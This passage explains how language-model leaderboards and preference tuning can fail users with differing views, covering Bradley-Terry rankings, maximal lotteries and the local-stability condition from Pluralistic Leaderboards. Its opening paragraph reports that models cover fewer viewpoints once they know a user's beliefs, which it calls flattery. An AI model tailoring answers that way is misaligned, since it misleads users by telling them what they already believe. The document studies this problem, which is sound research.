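Adapting to the user can also turn into flattery. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered fewer of the views found in public discussions once they knew what the user believed. A test of how well answers fit the user could reward this change, even though a test of how many views they cover penalises it. The right choice may depend on the request. Someone who asks for short answers should get them, but someone who mentions a political belief may still want to hear the other side.

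### Voting rules

Some voting rules handle cycles or minorities better than an average does. One such rule, maximal lotteries, chooses a model at random, with probabilities set so that no single model would beat the random choice in more than half of comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* links this rule to work on preference tuning. For the cycle between A, B and C, the rule chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so B, which came first under Bradley-Terry, is the least likely choice.

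*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on minorities. In its example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c on top, so the top three are the models the 40% like least. The paper also constructs a second population with the same pairwise results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. An evaluator therefore can't distinguish the two populations from pairwise win rates, however many votes they collect.

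Their remedy is to require local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a list of three, the limit is 33%. The list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, but a, b, f passes.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on Arena votes, with 20 models and a typical ranking for each of 20 kinds of prompt. When simulated users stayed close to those rankings, the top four and top five under Bradley-Terry both failed. Two new methods produced lists that passed at every length. But real users may not divide neatly by type of prompt. The new methods also require choosing which models each user compares, so Arena couldn't apply them to votes it already has.

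The condition protects a group only if the group makes up more than 1/k of users, so a top-ten list can ignore 9% of them. It also assumes that users will try several models from the list. If a developer can release only one model, k is 1 and the limit is 100%, so any model passes, even one that every user likes least.
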